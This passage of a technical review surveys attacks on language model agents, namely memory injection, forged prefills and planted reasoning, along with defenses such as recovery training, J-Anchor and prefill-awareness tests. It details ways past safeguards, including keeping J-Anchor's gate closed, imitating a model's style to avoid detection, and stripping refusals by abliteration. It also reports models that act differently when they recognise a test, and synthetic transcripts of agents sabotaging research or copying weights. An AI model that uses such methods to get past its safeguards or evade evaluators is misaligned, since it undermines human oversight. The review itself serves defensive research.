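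Developers can also instruct the agent to refuse suspicious requests to save a memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) refined such instructions automatically, but a stronger attack often got past them. On Kimi-K2.6, 64.6% of the stronger attack's injections succeeded, compared with 6.2% of the weaker attack's. On DeepSeek-v4, the rates were 21.8% and 0.4%.

None of these checks affects an attacker who edits the storage directly, because the edit never passes through them.

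### Is it better to check memories on retrieval?

Checking records when the agent retrieves them covers direct edits, since the agent can't use a record without retrieving it, but the check still has to recognise the false record. Tian and colleagues tried three detectors against the InjecMEM attack, and these lowered its overall success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A filter for unusual text stopped the attack completely, but it also blocked 71.8% of harmless records.

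*SMSR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that any fixed filter that judges memory records only by their content would let some harmful record through. The argument assumes an attacker with unlimited resources, so we can't infer from it how hard such a record would be to find. The paper concludes that the system must store each memory's source when saving the memory.

Judging memories by their source creates other problems. The screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discards a memory that contains an instruction unless it came from a trusted source. Someone who can edit the database could change the recorded source as well as the text, unless the system protects the source label separately. *Utility Under Attack* found that ranking memories by source gave no measurable protection. In one case, the ranking excluded every memory the agent needed for 120 questions, and accuracy fell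 to about 4%.

### Separate memories and fixed plans

Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic form of MINJA, because the attacker's records would never reach the victim. The attacker could still take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues note, or plant text through a tool that the victim's agent uses. Separate memories also prevent the agent from learning from other users' tasks. They help against direct edits only if each memory has its own access controls. An intruder who controls the whole database can change every user's memory.

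Another approach is to lock the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so that a hostile web page can't add steps. Laws and colleagues note that such defenses need a trusted controller, which the decentralised teams they study don't have. The defenses also fail if an attacker edits the plan before the system locks it, because the agent will then carry out the attacker's steps. Even if nobody edits the plan, an agent that reads the false note about Room 4 while planning will lock in a plan to book Room 9. To prevent this, the system would have to treat stored memories as untrusted too, which would make them much less useful for planning.

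### Checking the action instead of the memory

The remaining option is to check an action just before the agent takes it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) lists this alongside checks on writing and retrieval. For financial agents, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, or confirmation through a separate channel such as email. They warn that both make the agent less convenient, and that an attacker might be able to change the list.

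How well a confirmation check protects against memory injection depends on whether the model or the harness enforces it. In one benchmark, instructing the model to ask for confirmation before a transaction did not reliably stop the attack, and some of the planted memories claimed that the user had already approved the action. That claim would not affect a harness that always requires the user's confirmation.

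In the meeting room example, the harness could check the live booking system to see whether Room 4 is closed. This would work even if an attacker could edit everything in the agent's memory, as long as they couldn't also edit the booking system.

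## Can a model be made to recover from a corrupted state?

Checking an agent's actions limits the damage once a model has continued from a tampered state. Developers can also try to make the model recover, either by training it on replies and reasoning that start badly or by intervening while it writes. Both approaches rely on the original request, which remains in place when a reply is forged and still gives the model grounds to refuse.

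### Training on bad openings

Qi and colleagues, who described shallow alignment, also tested a remedy. They built 256 training examples, each from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. An example starts with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then switches abruptly to the refusal. In half the cases $k$ was zero, so the model also practised refusing from the start. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimised

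$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{1:k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term trains the model to give the refusal a high probability even after a harmful opening. The second pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its ordinary behavior. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the harmless requests had most of the weight.

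This small amount of training made Llama-2-7B-Chat much harder to attack. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token prefill. GCG, which attacks through the prompt, still succeeded on 19.0% of one set of requests, down from 65.6%. The model lost little usefulness. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

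### How deep does the protection go?

The longest prefill in that test had 40 tokens, well within the range the model had practised on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried longer ones. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma-2 model with this kind of recovery training refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The ordinary version refused almost none. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens, although the later Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never complied with the short openings that Brůna and colleagues tried. (The researchers looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that turned back later.)

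Yang and colleagues, who developed the J-Anchor defense, found that the depth of protection varies considerably between models. After recovery training, a short prefill succeeded at most 1.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, but 500-token prefills succeeded on 56% to 66% of requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, 500-token prefills succeeded on only 4% to 18%. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also protected deeper into the response than a standard method, but it was tested only up to the 128th token.

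Further training can also undo recovery training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the recovery-trained Gemma-2 model for 50 more steps on harmless instructions, and its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill dropped from 90% to 10%. A company that fine-tunes such a model for customer service might remove the protection without noticing.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes an older method, resetting, in which the model learns to produce a special reset token that discards the reply so far and starts it again. This avoids the problem of returning to a refusal after a long harmful passage, because a forged opening of any length would be discarded too. But the model has to produce the token while it is still continuing the harmful text, and the harness has to act on it.

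### Starting from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have the same weakness at an earlier stage. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, moved the first 200 words of reasoning from one model to another. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests by itself, but only 35% when it continued from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Conversely, the small model's share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51% when it started from the large model's reasoning.

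Peng and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers but gives the model little practice at recovering from a misleading start. Their method, RECAP, provides that practice by adding 500 words of misleading reasoning to about half of the safety-related training requests. The added reasoning favours helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Including harmless requests discourages the model from refusing everything.

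From each starting point, the model writes a group of $G$ continuations, and a scoring system gives each final answer a reward $R_i$. Training then compares each continuation with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes continuations with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely. It adjusts only the probabilities of tokens after the planted text, because the model did not choose the earlier ones.

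If every continuation in a group fails, the model has no better one to learn from, and the software drops the group. Training therefore works only if the model sometimes recovers from the planted text. In RECAP, planting 700 words worked less well than planting 500. Similarly, Yamabe and Sakuma's diffusion models failed to learn when their recovery training began with too much planted text. When requests were harmful, planting good reasoning worked less well than planting nothing, apparently because the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning.

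| 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers after planted unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests, nothing planted | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Score on the MATH-500 mathematics test | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

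RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same requests, so the gap between the last two columns comes from the planted reasoning. The third row is the most encouraging because it shows that the model did not become safer only by refusing more.

Peng and colleagues also designed two attacks to defeat RECAP. The first replaced the model's entire reasoning trace, so the model could not reconsider before answering. The 8-billion-parameter model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time. The second let the model recover, then added an instruction to disregard the discussion so far and inserted the same flawed reasoning again. After three rounds, 97.4% of answers were still safe, compared with 69.7% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

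Brůna and colleagues' most effective attack also supplied the start of the answer, which neither of these attacks did. The safety scores cover only the final answer, so they would not reflect harmful instructions in the reasoning, which the FAR.AI team counted as a success for the attacker.

### Which bad states should a model practise on?

RECAP trains models on a fixed set of flawed reasoning taken from other models. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this set covers too few of the mistakes a model might make, and that those mistakes change as the model learns. Its method collects mistakes from the model being trained.

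During training, a separate guard model checks the model's reasoning token by token. If two tokens in a row look unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and saves the part up to there. The model later has to continue from this saved beginning and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe. The software keeps only the 256 most recent beginnings, so they reflect the model's current mistakes.

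The researchers tested this by planting unsafe reasoning that the models had produced in response to disguised harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe answers when the model continued from the first 50 tokens of this reasoning, followed by the share when it continued from all of it.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP (reproduction) | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
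| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% / 8.4% | 31.3% / 11.5% | 38.9% / 14.5% | 74.8% / 39.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% / 13.0% | 52.8% / 22.0% | 72.4% / 40.7% | 82.1% / 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5% / 2.8% | 56.6% / 40.6% | 60.4% / 40.6% | 87.7% / 81.1% |

Self-ReSET scored highest in every test, but on the two distilled models it still often failed after a long stretch of unsafe reasoning. RECAP's scores are far below the 98.7% reported in its own paper. The requests here were harder, and the Self-ReSET team wrote its own version of RECAP because the code was not yet public. The table is therefore stronger evidence that recovery is difficult than that Self-ReSET is better than RECAP.

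Practice on its own mistakes may not prepare a model for tampering, because an attacker can choose a state that the model would never have reached by itself. The closest test used forged reasoning from the H-CoT attack, which disguises a harmful task as work already in progress. The untrained models never gave a safe answer. RECAP raised the share of safe answers to 2.0% on the Qwen model and 10.5% on the Llama model, and Self-ReSET raised it to 23.5% and 37%. Practice on a model's own mistakes evidently helps against unfamiliar forgeries, but most of those forgeries still worked.

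The guard model may be part of the problem. In a check of 2,935 partial traces, it rarely flagged a safe one but missed 904 of the roughly 2,600 unsafe ones. The model being trained gets no practice recovering from the traces that the guard misses, which are probably the better-disguised ones. The training did little harm elsewhere. The three models still answered at least 96% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and their mathematics scores rose slightly.

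### Asking for a fresh judgment

Any-Depth Alignment makes the model reassess its reply partway through, without changing its weights. It uses the assistant header, the markers in the chat template that open an assistant turn. During safety training, refusals come right after this header, so the model's tendency to refuse is strongest there. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful reply often produces a refusal.

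In the simpler version, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the reply ends. Otherwise, the software deletes the copy and the original reply continues.

The other version doesn't generate any text. It reads the model's internal state $h$ at the inserted header and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful as

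$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from a simple probe trained on harmful and harmless conversations. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, whereas a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token reply.

As replies grew longer, the model's internal state at the header separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly, presumably because there was more evidence to judge, while the state at the last ordinary token became less informative. A long forged passage therefore makes harm easier to detect from the header, even though it defeats recovery training.

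With the simpler version, Gemma-2 refused 79% to 94% of requests after a 500-token prefill, while the probe stopped at least 99.7%. At 2,500 tokens, the probe still stopped close to 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4, whose internal states outsiders can't read, the simpler version restored the refusal rate to over 95%. It worked less well on models with weak safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, because inserting the header can only trigger refusals the model has already learned. The probe still worked on those models, which suggests that their internal states represented the harm even when they didn't refuse.

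The probe also survived further training much better than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, it still stopped over 99% of 100-token prefill attacks on Gemma-2, and after training on harmful answers it stopped about 90%. This could be useful to a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model but runs it on its own servers. If the software streams the reply as the model writes it, both versions let some harmful text through before the next check.

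### How J-Anchor works

J-Anchor (November 2026) also uses the assistant header, but as a record of how the model reacted before it reached the forged text. It changes the model's internal activity continuously instead of stopping at intervals to check.

Yang and colleagues first tracked two signals through a forged opening using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal state is likely to lead to later. One signal corresponds to refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other to words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They measured both in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests.

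| Llama-3.1-8B, one layer | Start of forged opening | End of forged opening | Model's own writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal signal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harm signal, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harm signal, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal signal nearly vanished. The harm signal had already dropped steeply by the first column, from 3.80 at the header, but it stayed well above the level for a harmless request.

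The defense then works in four steps:

1. **Read the header.** The software records the strength of each refusal direction, $z_{a,i}$, and of the harm signal, $z_{a,H}$, before the model processes any forged text.
2. **Decide whether to act.** In each of three chosen layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal signal and the harm signal. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the model alone. Yang and colleagues call this the gate.
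3. **Set a target.** For each refusal direction, the target is $z_i^\star = \rho \max(z_{a,i}, z_{a,H})$, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model.
4. **Correct the shortfall.** At each token $t$, the software adjusts the internal state $h_t$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \|h_t\| \sum_i \sigma_i\,\max(z_i^\star - z_{t,i},\, 0)\; u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is a refusal direction, $z_{t,i}$ is its current strength, and $\sigma_i$ converts standard deviations back into the model's scale. The software never corrects a direction whose target is zero or less. Within the forged text, it corrects any other direction whose strength is below its target. Once the model is writing freely, the software corrects a direction only if its strength has fallen below the level at the header.

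A $\rho$ of 3 sets a target three times as strong as the signal at the header. Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal, but it is closer to a strong push towards refusal, with the header determining its size.

### How well does it work?

The main test paired three sets of harmful requests with one short opening that agreed to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, attack success rates ranged from 54.1% to 89.0% without a defense and were at most 3.8% with J-Anchor. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the highest rate with J-Anchor was 5.0%. When the forged passage was 500 tokens long, J-Anchor reduced success rates from more than 80% to at most 11.5% across all four models.

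The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method on Qwen3.5-4B, using the 500-token attack.

| Version of J-Anchor | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0–1.0% | 6.4% | 87% |
| No gate | 0–0.3% | 8.8% | 43% |
| Same target for every request | 0–1.3% | 42.0% | 87% |
| Target ignores the harm signal | 9.0–23.9% | 8.0% | 87% |
| Corrects the forged text only | 7.0–18.2% | 6.4% | 87% |
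| Corrects the model's own writing only | 1.0–4.8% | 8.4% | 87% |

The gate does almost nothing to stop attacks, but removing it halved the model's accuracy on a test of hard mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same test fell from 55% to 23%. A constant push towards refusal evidently disturbs reasoning unrelated to safety.

The complete method also made the models somewhat more cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals stayed at 7.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma-4. On a second set, Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose from 11.7% to 17.0%.

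Yang and colleagues present low over-refusal as J-Anchor's main advantage over Any-Depth Alignment, but that advantage depends on which judge is used. They scored the same defenses with WildGuard, a specialised classifier, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| XSTest refusals | J-Anchor, WildGuard | Any-Depth probe, WildGuard | J-Anchor, DeepSeek | Any-Depth probe, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
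| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.0% | 60.4% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.4% | 40.8% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.6% | 21.2% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The probe refused far too often on three of the models when WildGuard counted the refusals, but less often than J-Anchor on all four when DeepSeek counted them. J-Anchor has a clearer advantage in mathematics, where the probe lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from 92% to 80% and J-Anchor lowered it only to 90%. DeepSeek also graded these answers, more leniently than the exact matching that produced the 87% above. Yang and colleagues had to train their own probes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, so a better probe might do less damage.

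### Does fading refusal explain the attack?

The refusal signal tends to fade when attacks succeed, but the fading may not be why they succeed. If a prefill works mainly because models continue what they have started, as Kwon argues, the fading may be only a side effect.

Kwon also tried strengthening the harm signal during a reply. Strengthening it in the first half restored refusals to 42%, as much as strengthening it throughout, while the second half yielded only 6% even at double strength. Kwon concludes that restoring refusal is a fallback whose value depends on the model. J-Anchor gets much better results with a stronger and more precisely targeted intervention, but these don't show which explanation is right, because a strong enough intervention could overcome the forged text's influence whatever its cause.

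Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with pushes in random directions, and the results differed by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the short attack still succeeded on 49.5% of requests under random pushes, so the direction matters there. On Gemma-4, random pushes cut success to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. Any strong disturbance may be enough to break that model's continuation.

### Were the attacks adapted to the defense?

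Yang and colleagues ran three automated prompt attacks, GCG, PAIR and TAP. They tuned the prompts against the undefended model, then tried the same prompts on the defended one. Even without tuning against the defense, PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording a request for another, succeeded on 21% of requests to Qwen3.5-4B with J-Anchor switched on.

Crescendo was the only attack that adapted to the defense. It leads up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns, adjusting its approach based on the model's replies. Combined with a 500-token prefill, it succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, down from 89. The gate never opened in 16 of the conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply. It opened in the other 84, only one of which ended in a harmful reply.

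An attacker who knew about J-Anchor would therefore try to keep the gate closed. A forged earlier turn might do this, because the model processes it before the header, so it can change the reading at the header. The prefill tests were also fairly easy. The short attack used the same opening for every request, whereas Struppek and colleagues tried 115 openings per request. The tests ran the Qwen models with reasoning switched off, so they give no evidence about forged reasoning traces.

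### What if the attacker holds the weights?

Anyone running an open-weight model can delete the code for Any-Depth Alignment or J-Anchor, just as they can delete the sampler checks for diffusion models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for services where the operator controls the software.

Recovery training is harder to remove because it changes the weights, but the attacker can change them again. When Qi and colleagues trained the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six steps. Their recovery-trained version resisted somewhat better in several cases but remained vulnerable. An attacker may not even need to train a model, since people have published versions of many models with the refusals removed by abliteration, a direct edit to the weights.

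Struppek and colleagues examined whether resistance to prefills is still useful for open-weight models if abliterated versions are freely available. They compared prefill attacks with abliterated versions of three models, sending each of these versions every harmful request five times with no prefill.

| Model | Success, stripped model | Success, at least one prefill strategy | Better answer came from |
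|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 99% or more | Prefill, in 86.9% of pairs |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Close to 100% | Stripped model, in 85.8% of pairs |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | About 75% | Stripped model, in 92.2% of pairs |

The success rates are similar, although the prefill attacks had 115 tries per request and the stripped models had only five. For the last column, the researchers took the most helpful successful reply from each side, favouring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 compare them for clarity, completeness and depth. They call this comparison preliminary. It doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, and stripping may damage a model's general abilities.

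With the two Qwen models, blocking every prefill would gain a developer little against this kind of attacker, who could get better answers from a stripped copy. But with GPT-OSS-120B, the prefill usually gave a better answer than the stripped copy, so blocking it would leave the attacker worse off. The stripped copy would still work on nearly every request. Prefills may also become more competitive as attackers adapt them. An opening tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the share of pairs in which the prefilled answer won from about 8% to 28.5%.

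Prefill resistance is more useful when the attacker can't switch to another model. A customer of a closed model can't edit its weights to remove refusals. Someone who tampers with another person's session has to attack whatever model the victim is using, even if its weights are public. But all these methods bring a model back to a refusal, so they help the victim only if the tampered state leads to something the model would normally refuse. They don't help against a false note that Room 4 is closed, for example, because refusing is the wrong response to it.

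## Can a model tell that its earlier words were altered?

Refusing does not help against changes that look harmless, but a model might be able to deal with them if it recognised words it had not written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this ability prefill awareness, and define it as distinguishing what the model wrote in the current conversation from what someone else added or changed on the assistant's side.

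Researchers use two measures of how a model responds when its earlier words have been altered. Detection means the model, when asked, says the text is not its own. Resistance means the model returns to the position it would normally take, whether or not it mentions anything odd.

### Indie games or blockbusters?

Harmful text is a poor test of whether a model can detect tampering, because the model may reject the text for its content without noticing that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences.

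The researchers then altered the model's side of the conversation in one of three places:

- its reasoning, with a train of thought that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence
- the start of its answer, with about 25 words in favour of one option
- an earlier turn, with a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final decision

In the main tests, the model had written the planted text itself in a separate session, where it was instructed to argue for a given option. Some texts argued for the model's real preference and others against it. This controls for the direction of the argument, because a model that only noticed opinions it didn't hold would have no reason to flag text that agreed with it.

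After each reply, the researchers asked whether any of the model's earlier content had been inserted, and required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{not me} \mid \text{altered}) + P(\text{me} \mid \text{untouched})\Big].$$

Suppose a model sees 100 altered replies and 100 untouched ones. If it answers "not me" every time, it is right only about the altered replies and scores 50%, the same as guessing. If it catches 35 of the altered replies and never flags an untouched one, it scores 67.5%.

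Opus 4.5 came close to the second case. When the planted reasoning opposed its preference, it raised no false alarms on untouched text but missed about 65% of the altered replies, for a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It resisted 48.6% of them. It caught 35% of altered answer openings but only 9% of forged earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of altered reasoning, while four of the eight models in the study almost never flagged anything.

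These rates depend heavily on how the model is questioned. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose to 96% when the researchers let it think before answering. Its accuracy fell when they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks. The altered "reasoning" was an imitation block in the visible answer, because customers can't write to Opus's real reasoning.

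### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Whether Opus 4.5 was better at detecting the tampering or at resisting it depended on which text the researchers had altered.

| Altered text | Resisted, but called the text its own | Called the text foreign, but went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
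| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

Whether a model resists planted text depends mostly on its preference. In every model, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed. Some of this difference follows from the definition of resistance, because a model that ignored the planted text and always gave its usual answer would resist all the opposing texts and none of the agreeing ones, even if it never recognised the tampering. A follow-up test that included less stable preferences is more informative. Opus 4.5 resisted more often when its original preference had been more consistent, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

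Detection depends more on style, at least in Claude models. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the planted text while keeping its position and arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Rewording made no difference to the detection rate of Gemini 3 Flash, which detected opposing opinions more readily than agreeing ones.

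Some models that seemed unable to detect tampering did detect it when the change of style was bigger. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of planted texts rewritten in capital letters, but 96% of those rewritten in cutesy internet speech.

The gap between the two measures widened on more serious questions. On items about ethics and about whether the model would seek power or deceive people, Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. It rejected the planted position but treated it as a trick question or its own mistake, and almost never as text written by someone else.

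Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a possible reason for the split inside Llama-3.1-70B. The model's predictions are more confident when it continues its own text than when it continues another model's, and surprising words make them less confident. These changes in confidence happen automatically, but the model uses a different mechanism when it has to say whether someone supplied its opening.

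Researchers asked a model to think of a food, started its answer with a sentence about haggis, and then asked whether that sentence had been prefilled. Across five topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth, although the answer had not changed. The model had apparently compared the answer with what it had planned to say when it read the question.

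The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just before the verdict. This suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report on a prefill, which would help explain why models seldom mention prefills unprompted. An attacker who can write to the cache might therefore be able to hide a forged prefill from the model. The evidence comes from simple prompts and one older model.

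### Recognising the author or disliking the text?

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models on harmful requests. After a prefill had drawn out a harmful reply, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of these replies as intended. The researchers compared this with how often each model claimed its ordinary replies:

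$$\Delta = P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{prefill}).$$

A model that always denied writing prefilled replies and always acknowledged writing its own would score 100 points. Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 74.1, while models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored around zero or below.

Most of this apparent recognition seems to come from the models' tendency to refuse. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from each model's weights, the difference shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six models they edited, although removing a random direction also reduced it in some of them. The Qwen models showed almost no difference when the planted text was harmless, so they had been disowning text because it was harmful, not because it was planted. The two Gemma models, however, also reacted to harmless planted text. When asked whether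 anyone had tampered with the reply, the larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not anyone had.

### What gave the agent transcripts away

Agent transcripts contain many more clues, some unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues gave models long records of agents fixing software bugs, along with ordinary chats, and asked whether the model had written the assistant's part. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on the software tasks and 52.3% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41.0% on the software tasks and 74.0% on the chats. A general ability to recognize one's own writing should not vary so much with the type of transcript.

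GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model used success as one clue, and were more likely to say a software transcript was their own if the fix had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro said a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The testing software gave the models another clue by sometimes attaching a hidden tag of scrambled-looking data to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The models received the tag, but the researchers could not see it in their transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 gave the tag as its reason for answering "not me". The answer was correct but had nothing to do with recognising its own writing. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's answers on chats by 24 percentage points.

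The reasons models give need the same caution, because models often wrongly explain the effects of a planted thought. In the preference tests, Opus 4.5 cited a structural oddity, mainly the visible thinking tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning. The paper's examples of untouched replies contain the same tag, but Opus did not flag untouched replies, so the tag can't be the whole reason.

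To compare models on the same material, the researchers also took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time. However, it had written none of the original turns, so this test measures how well a model detects a change of author, which is only part of recognising its own writing.

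### Would awareness work as a defense?

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could be the basis of a defense. But someone has to ask the model whether its earlier words were altered. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models only to continue the altered conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. An attacker who controls the session won't ask, so the provider would have to ask in a separate call that the attacker can't see or edit.

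Even a small rate of false alarms would make the answers hard to act on. If one conversation in 1,000 were altered, a model that caught 35% of those and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would raise about 35 correct alarms and 500 false ones in 100,000 conversations. A correct alarm would also be little help in finding what to repair. Opus 4.6 was the best at noticing that a turn had changed but among the worst at picking out the changed sentences.

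An attacker can also imitate the model's style, the cue Claude models rely on most. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the planted text five examples of the target's normal replies, which any customer could collect. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning, from 35% to 0% for altered answer openings, and from 9% to 0% for altered earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell less, because a better imitation doesn't change the model's preferences. But resistance requires an existing preference to return to, and a model has none about facts such as whether Room 4 is closed.

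A system prompt that described prefill attacks raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. But with this warning, the model also retracted its genuine earlier answer 12% of the time, up from 1%.

Training a model to recognise prefills may make it more vulnerable to prefill attacks. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to identify their ordinary replies as their own and prefilled ones as not their own. All the models with at least 8 billion parameters improved at this, but prefill attacks became more successful on most of the nine, by as much as 28.6 percentage points. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. They suggest that the training changed the same weights that the model uses to continue a prefill, and recommend screening the output with an independent filter instead.

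A model that is too suspicious would be a nuisance in ordinary use. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. A more detailed question, with a list of signs to look for, raised its balanced accuracy from 54.3% to 86.3%. The study didn't test whether Opus 4.6 would abandon the work after answering "not me", but an agent that treated its own record as altered might repeat finished steps or undo a correct repair. A model can also be right that it didn't write some text and still have no reason to stop. Developers write the opening of a reply to set its format, and a new model may take over a task that an older one started.

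### The effect on safety evaluations

Safety researchers also tamper with models' words. Some failures are too rare to wait for, so researchers write the beginning of one themselves and see what the model does next. If the model can tell that it didn't write that beginning, its response may not show how it would behave after a real failure.

Wang and colleagues found signs that a model can tell when earlier messages aren't its own. Their test uses 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing things like sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission, and measures whether a model continues the misconduct. Newer models usually don't, and GPT-5.2 avoided it about 94% of the time. But when asked, Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages weren't its own in 88% of the transcripts. A model might stop because it objects to the misconduct or because it thinks the transcript is fake, and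 the score would be the same either way. It's also unclear whether the 88% reflects an ability to spot fakes, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus misbehaving this badly and couldn't check whether it would disown those too.

No one knows how much this distorts the results. In the preference tests, rewording the planted text changed how often models detected it far more than it changed their behavior, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that a test is invalid. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, gives more cause for concern. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. The paper also distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so and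 acting on it. Detection and resistance likewise need to be measured separately.

Evaluators, like attackers, can make their insertions harder to notice by imitating the model. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) mostly inserted phrases that the model often wrote in its reasoning, because a phrase it would never write might lead to strange continuations. Evaluators should also read the raw requests, where the hidden tags were visible, and measure detection alongside whatever else they are testing.

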